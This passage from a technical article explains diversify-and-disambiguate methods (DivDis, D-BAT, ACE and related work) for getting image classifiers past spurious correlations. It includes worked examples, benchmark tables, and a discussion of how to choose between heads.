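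| One follows the background, the other always answers "cow" | 0 | 0.69 |
| One follows the background, the other follows the animal | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why Lee and colleagues don't simply reward disagreement. Two heads that disagree on every picture use the same feature, while heads that follow different features disagree on only half of these pictures.

### Choosing a head

The loss doesn't show which head has learned the intended concept, so someone has to supply more information. Lee and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most efficient is to label the few unlabelled pictures on which the heads' predictions differ most, then keep the head that gets the most right. One can also label a random selection, or use Grad-CAM heatmaps on the labelled pictures to see which part of a picture each head depends on.

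Lee and colleagues tested all three methods on pictures that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. The digit matched the vehicle in every labelled picture. One additional label was enough to identify the vehicle head when they chose the picture by how much the heads disagreed on it, and 32 were enough when they chose pictures at random. Heatmaps also distinguished the heads, because they highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, although both heads predicted the same label.

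Lee and colleagues also prove a guarantee for random selection. With N heads, m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ² labels are enough to find the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best two heads. For two heads whose error rates differ by 50 points, 36 labels are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

Choosing pictures by a single head's uncertainty instead would be a mistake. A head with the weights (0, 4) gives a cow on sand a 98 per cent probability of being a camel, so it has little uncertainty about the picture that would reveal its error. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) makes the same point with a similar two-feature example, in which a model that has learned a misleading feature is confidently wrong.

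### Results

Lee and colleagues took three existing datasets and removed every training example that broke the correlation. In Waterbirds, for instance, only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land remained. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and misleading feature that a classifier handles worst. JTT and Group DRO are older methods that give extra weight to training examples with high losses or from groups the classifier handles badly.

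| Task and misleading feature | Ordinary training | Better of JTT and Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird; background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open; lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive; smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair; high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up; big lips | 23.0% | 49.3% | 73.5% |
| Relation between two sentences; negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

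DivDis did better in five of the six comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. But it also had unlabelled pictures in which the correlation was broken, and 16 labels for choosing the head. The older methods had neither, and the training data contained no exceptions to the correlation for them to emphasise. In a fairer comparison, two fine-tuning methods had up to 128 labelled pictures from the new distribution, and DivDis did better with four. DivDis also needed its disagreement penalty. When Lee and colleagues trained two ordinary networks on the bird pictures and chose between them in the same way, the worst-group accuracy was only 36.0 per cent.

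Results on less artificial data are more mixed. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, DivDis correctly classified 90.4 per cent of the images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best competing method. On the original CelebA photographs of celebrities, where the correlation has exceptions, DivDis's worst-group accuracy was 55.0 per cent. JTT reached 81.1 per cent when its settings were tuned for the worst group, but 40.6 per cent when tuned for average accuracy.

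Concepts are harder to separate when there are more of them. In one test, each picture contained four images, and each image predicted the label during training. DivDis with four heads reached 99.4 per cent on the handwritten digits, 75.1 per cent on house numbers and 66.1 per cent on clothing. On the vehicle photographs, its best head scored 53.4 per cent, barely better than guessing.

### How often the heads should disagree

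The correct pair of heads has the lowest mutual information only if the animal and background are mismatched in half of the unlabelled pictures. If a tenth are mismatched, the correct pair has a mutual information of 0.37. If all are mismatched, it has 0.69, the same as two copies of one head, because each head's answer can then be determined from the other's.

D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models to agree on the training data and disagree on the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled picture its penalty is

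−log [ P₁(cow) P₂(camel) + P₁(camel) P₂(cow) ]

which is zero only if the two models are certain of opposite answers. This suits unlabelled pictures that are all mismatched, where DivDis does worst.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed both predictions on the pictures that combine digits and vehicles. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the share of mismatched pictures moved away from each method's ideal. Neither using more heads nor changing the penalty's strength made up for the loss.

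Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of network architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. They also proved that disagreement alone guarantees very little, because for any set of n test pictures, one can construct 2n − 1 labelling rules that differ from each other on at least half of the pictures and do no better than guessing. The heads find useful concepts only because the network learns some features more easily than others.

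Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address the problem of the mismatched share. Their method, ACE, doesn't require disagreement on every unlabelled picture, or on exactly half. With two heads, each training step works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled picture, multiply head 1's probability of "cow" by head 2's probability of "camel", and do the same with the labels exchanged.
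2. Select the pictures with the highest products for each of the two kinds of disagreement.
3. Train the heads towards those opposite answers as if they were labels, and ignore the other unlabelled pictures.

The number of selected pictures depends on an assumed minimum share of mismatches. Training starts with a share of zero and gradually raises it toward that minimum. The heads therefore become more certain on the pictures where they already differ most, and nothing forces them to disagree on a picture of a cow in a meadow.

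Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, with between 10 and 100 per cent of the unlabelled examples mismatched. DivDis had its best results at 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100. ACE, which assumes a minimum mismatched share, beat both at 10 per cent when that minimum was set to 10. With the minimum set to 50, it beat both from 50 per cent upwards but did poorly below that. Using ACE therefore still requires a reasonable guess about the mismatched share, though a minimum is easier to guess than an exact figure. Both this study and the one by Benoit and colleagues used test labels to match heads to concepts, so they measure whether a good head exists but not how easily someone could pick it out.

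*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a trained network. It adds adjustable layers and searches for settings that keep the network's accuracy but change its individual predictions. It found several such variants on digits, chest X-rays and small photographs without retraining the network.

### The tank classifier

An old and probably invented story describes a neural network that seemed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had only learned to recognise the weather. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated this failure for the company Aligned AI in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and used them to fine-tune a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The classifier correctly labelled all 30 of the training pictures they display. It mixed up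 tanks and forests in new pictures where brightness no longer matched the subject in this way, because it had learned to tell the training pictures apart by brightness.

Aligned AI's algorithm then used the unlabelled pictures to produce a second classifier that also fitted the original labels. To find out what the new classifier had learned, Leask and colleagues looked for the pictures on which the two classifiers disagreed most. They show one picture that only the old classifier labelled as a tank and one that only the new classifier did. These two pictures were enough to show that the new classifier relied on the tanks.

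The post's evidence is rows of pictures sorted by the classifier's certainty. It gives no technical details or accuracy figures, and a reader who asked how the method worked was promised a paper. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, cite the tank example but describe ACE only as a proprietary algorithm. Daniels and colleagues published the loss in 2025, but the six datasets in their main comparison don't include the tanks, and the original demonstration may have used an earlier version of the method. The tank demonstration is best read as an illustration of how to inspect two classifiers, and the bird pictures are better evidence that the training works.

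Armstrong and colleagues used a similar form of inspection in a video game. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" explained the reward equally well. ACE produced a candidate reward function for each. A person then had to choose between two images, one with a high score under each function. After further training with the chosen function, the agent reached randomly placed coins in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for an ordinary agent and 55.50 per cent for a rule of always moving right.

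### Maximising disagreement instead of activation

Looking at the pictures that activate each head most might not have worked as well for the tanks. Real heads rarely separate two features completely. For example, the animal head might have weights (3, 1) and the background head (1, 3).

| Picture | Animal head's logit | Background head's logit | Difference in the probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|---|
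| Cow on grass | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | 2 | −2 | 0.76 |
| Camel on grass | −2 | 2 | −0.76 |
| Camel on sand | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Both heads respond most strongly to a cow on grass, so their top pictures would look the same. Their outputs differ most on the cow on sand and the camel on grass, and those two pictures show what each head follows.

The same happens if we search for an input of length 1 instead of choosing among real pictures. Maximising the animal head's logit gives (0.95, 0.32), a cow with some grass, and maximising the background head's logit gives (0.32, 0.95), grass with some cow. Maximising the first logit minus the second gives (0.71, −0.71), a cow on sand. Subtracting one head's logit from the other's cancels what the heads have in common, just as subtracting the two logits removed the grass from the lion image.

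The difference in probability is better than the difference in logits for finding conflicting decisions. A picture with logits of 10 and 4 has a larger logit difference than the cow on sand, but both heads are almost certain that it shows a cow, and their probabilities differ by only 0.018. As with a single softmax, though, a search on probabilities can be slow if it starts from a typical cow, where both heads are certain.

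An image that maximises the disagreement between the two heads also can't reveal a mistake that both heads share. If all the cows were photographed in the morning and both heads had learned to respond to long shadows, the shadows' effects on the two outputs would cancel. Activation maximisation on either head might still show the shadows.

### Generated images of disagreement

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, generated such images for pairs of separate ImageNet classifiers. They maximised

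p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)

where f and g are the classifiers, y is a chosen class and x is the image. Stable Diffusion produced the image, starting from a description such as "a photograph of a goblet". The search adjusted the generator's initial noise and its internal version of the description, and left both classifiers unchanged.

One pair was a standard vision transformer and a version trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. Both usually recognised the initial image. Changing the image to maximise the resistant version's advantage kept the object's shape but made its surfaces smooth and cartoon-like, and the standard version's confidence fell to zero. This agrees with earlier findings that such training makes classifiers depend more on shape.

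Augustin and colleagues also compared a CLIP classifier, which chooses the class whose name best matches the image, with ConvNeXt, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The images generated to score higher under CLIP than under ConvNeXt showed waffles for "waffle iron", a spoon on a wooden table for "wooden spoon", and the words "space bar" in front of a starry background for the key on a keyboard. CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name. The classifiers made the same errors on similar scenes found in a large collection of real pictures, so the errors didn't depend on the image generator.

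Two classifiers can disagree without either being right. A search comparing ConvNeXt with a vision transformer on "goblet" produced an image of an empty wine glass, which ConvNeXt labelled "goblet" and the transformer labelled "red wine".

One could run the same search on two heads of one network without needing a real picture of a cow on sand. Augustin and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if the heads had already learned different concepts.

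### When the unlabelled pictures never separate the concepts

If all the unlabelled cows also stand on grass and all the camels on sand, an animal head and a background head always give the same answer. Their mutual information is 0.69, the highest possible value here, so DivDis penalises the correct pair as heavily as two identical heads. The heads can lower the penalty only by disagreeing about something else, such as the lighting, or by becoming less accurate. Benoit and colleagues explain that both DivDis and D-BAT should get closer to guessing as the unlabelled data approach this condition, because no disagreement on those pictures can distinguish the two concepts.

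More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that learn from labelled data collected in several environments. If the misleading feature behaves the same way in all of them, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

Inspecting the real pictures on which the heads disagree most could also mislead. They would show whatever minor difference the heads had learned, and someone might mistake it for the main ambiguity in the labels. A generated picture of a cow on sand wouldn't necessarily help, since both heads might have learned to rely on the background and would then classify the cow as a camel.

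The remedy is to collect pictures that break the correlation, but that may require knowing about it in advance. Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, where many patients with the condition already had a drain in the chest. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. But they had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which was possible only because earlier researchers had discovered the problem.
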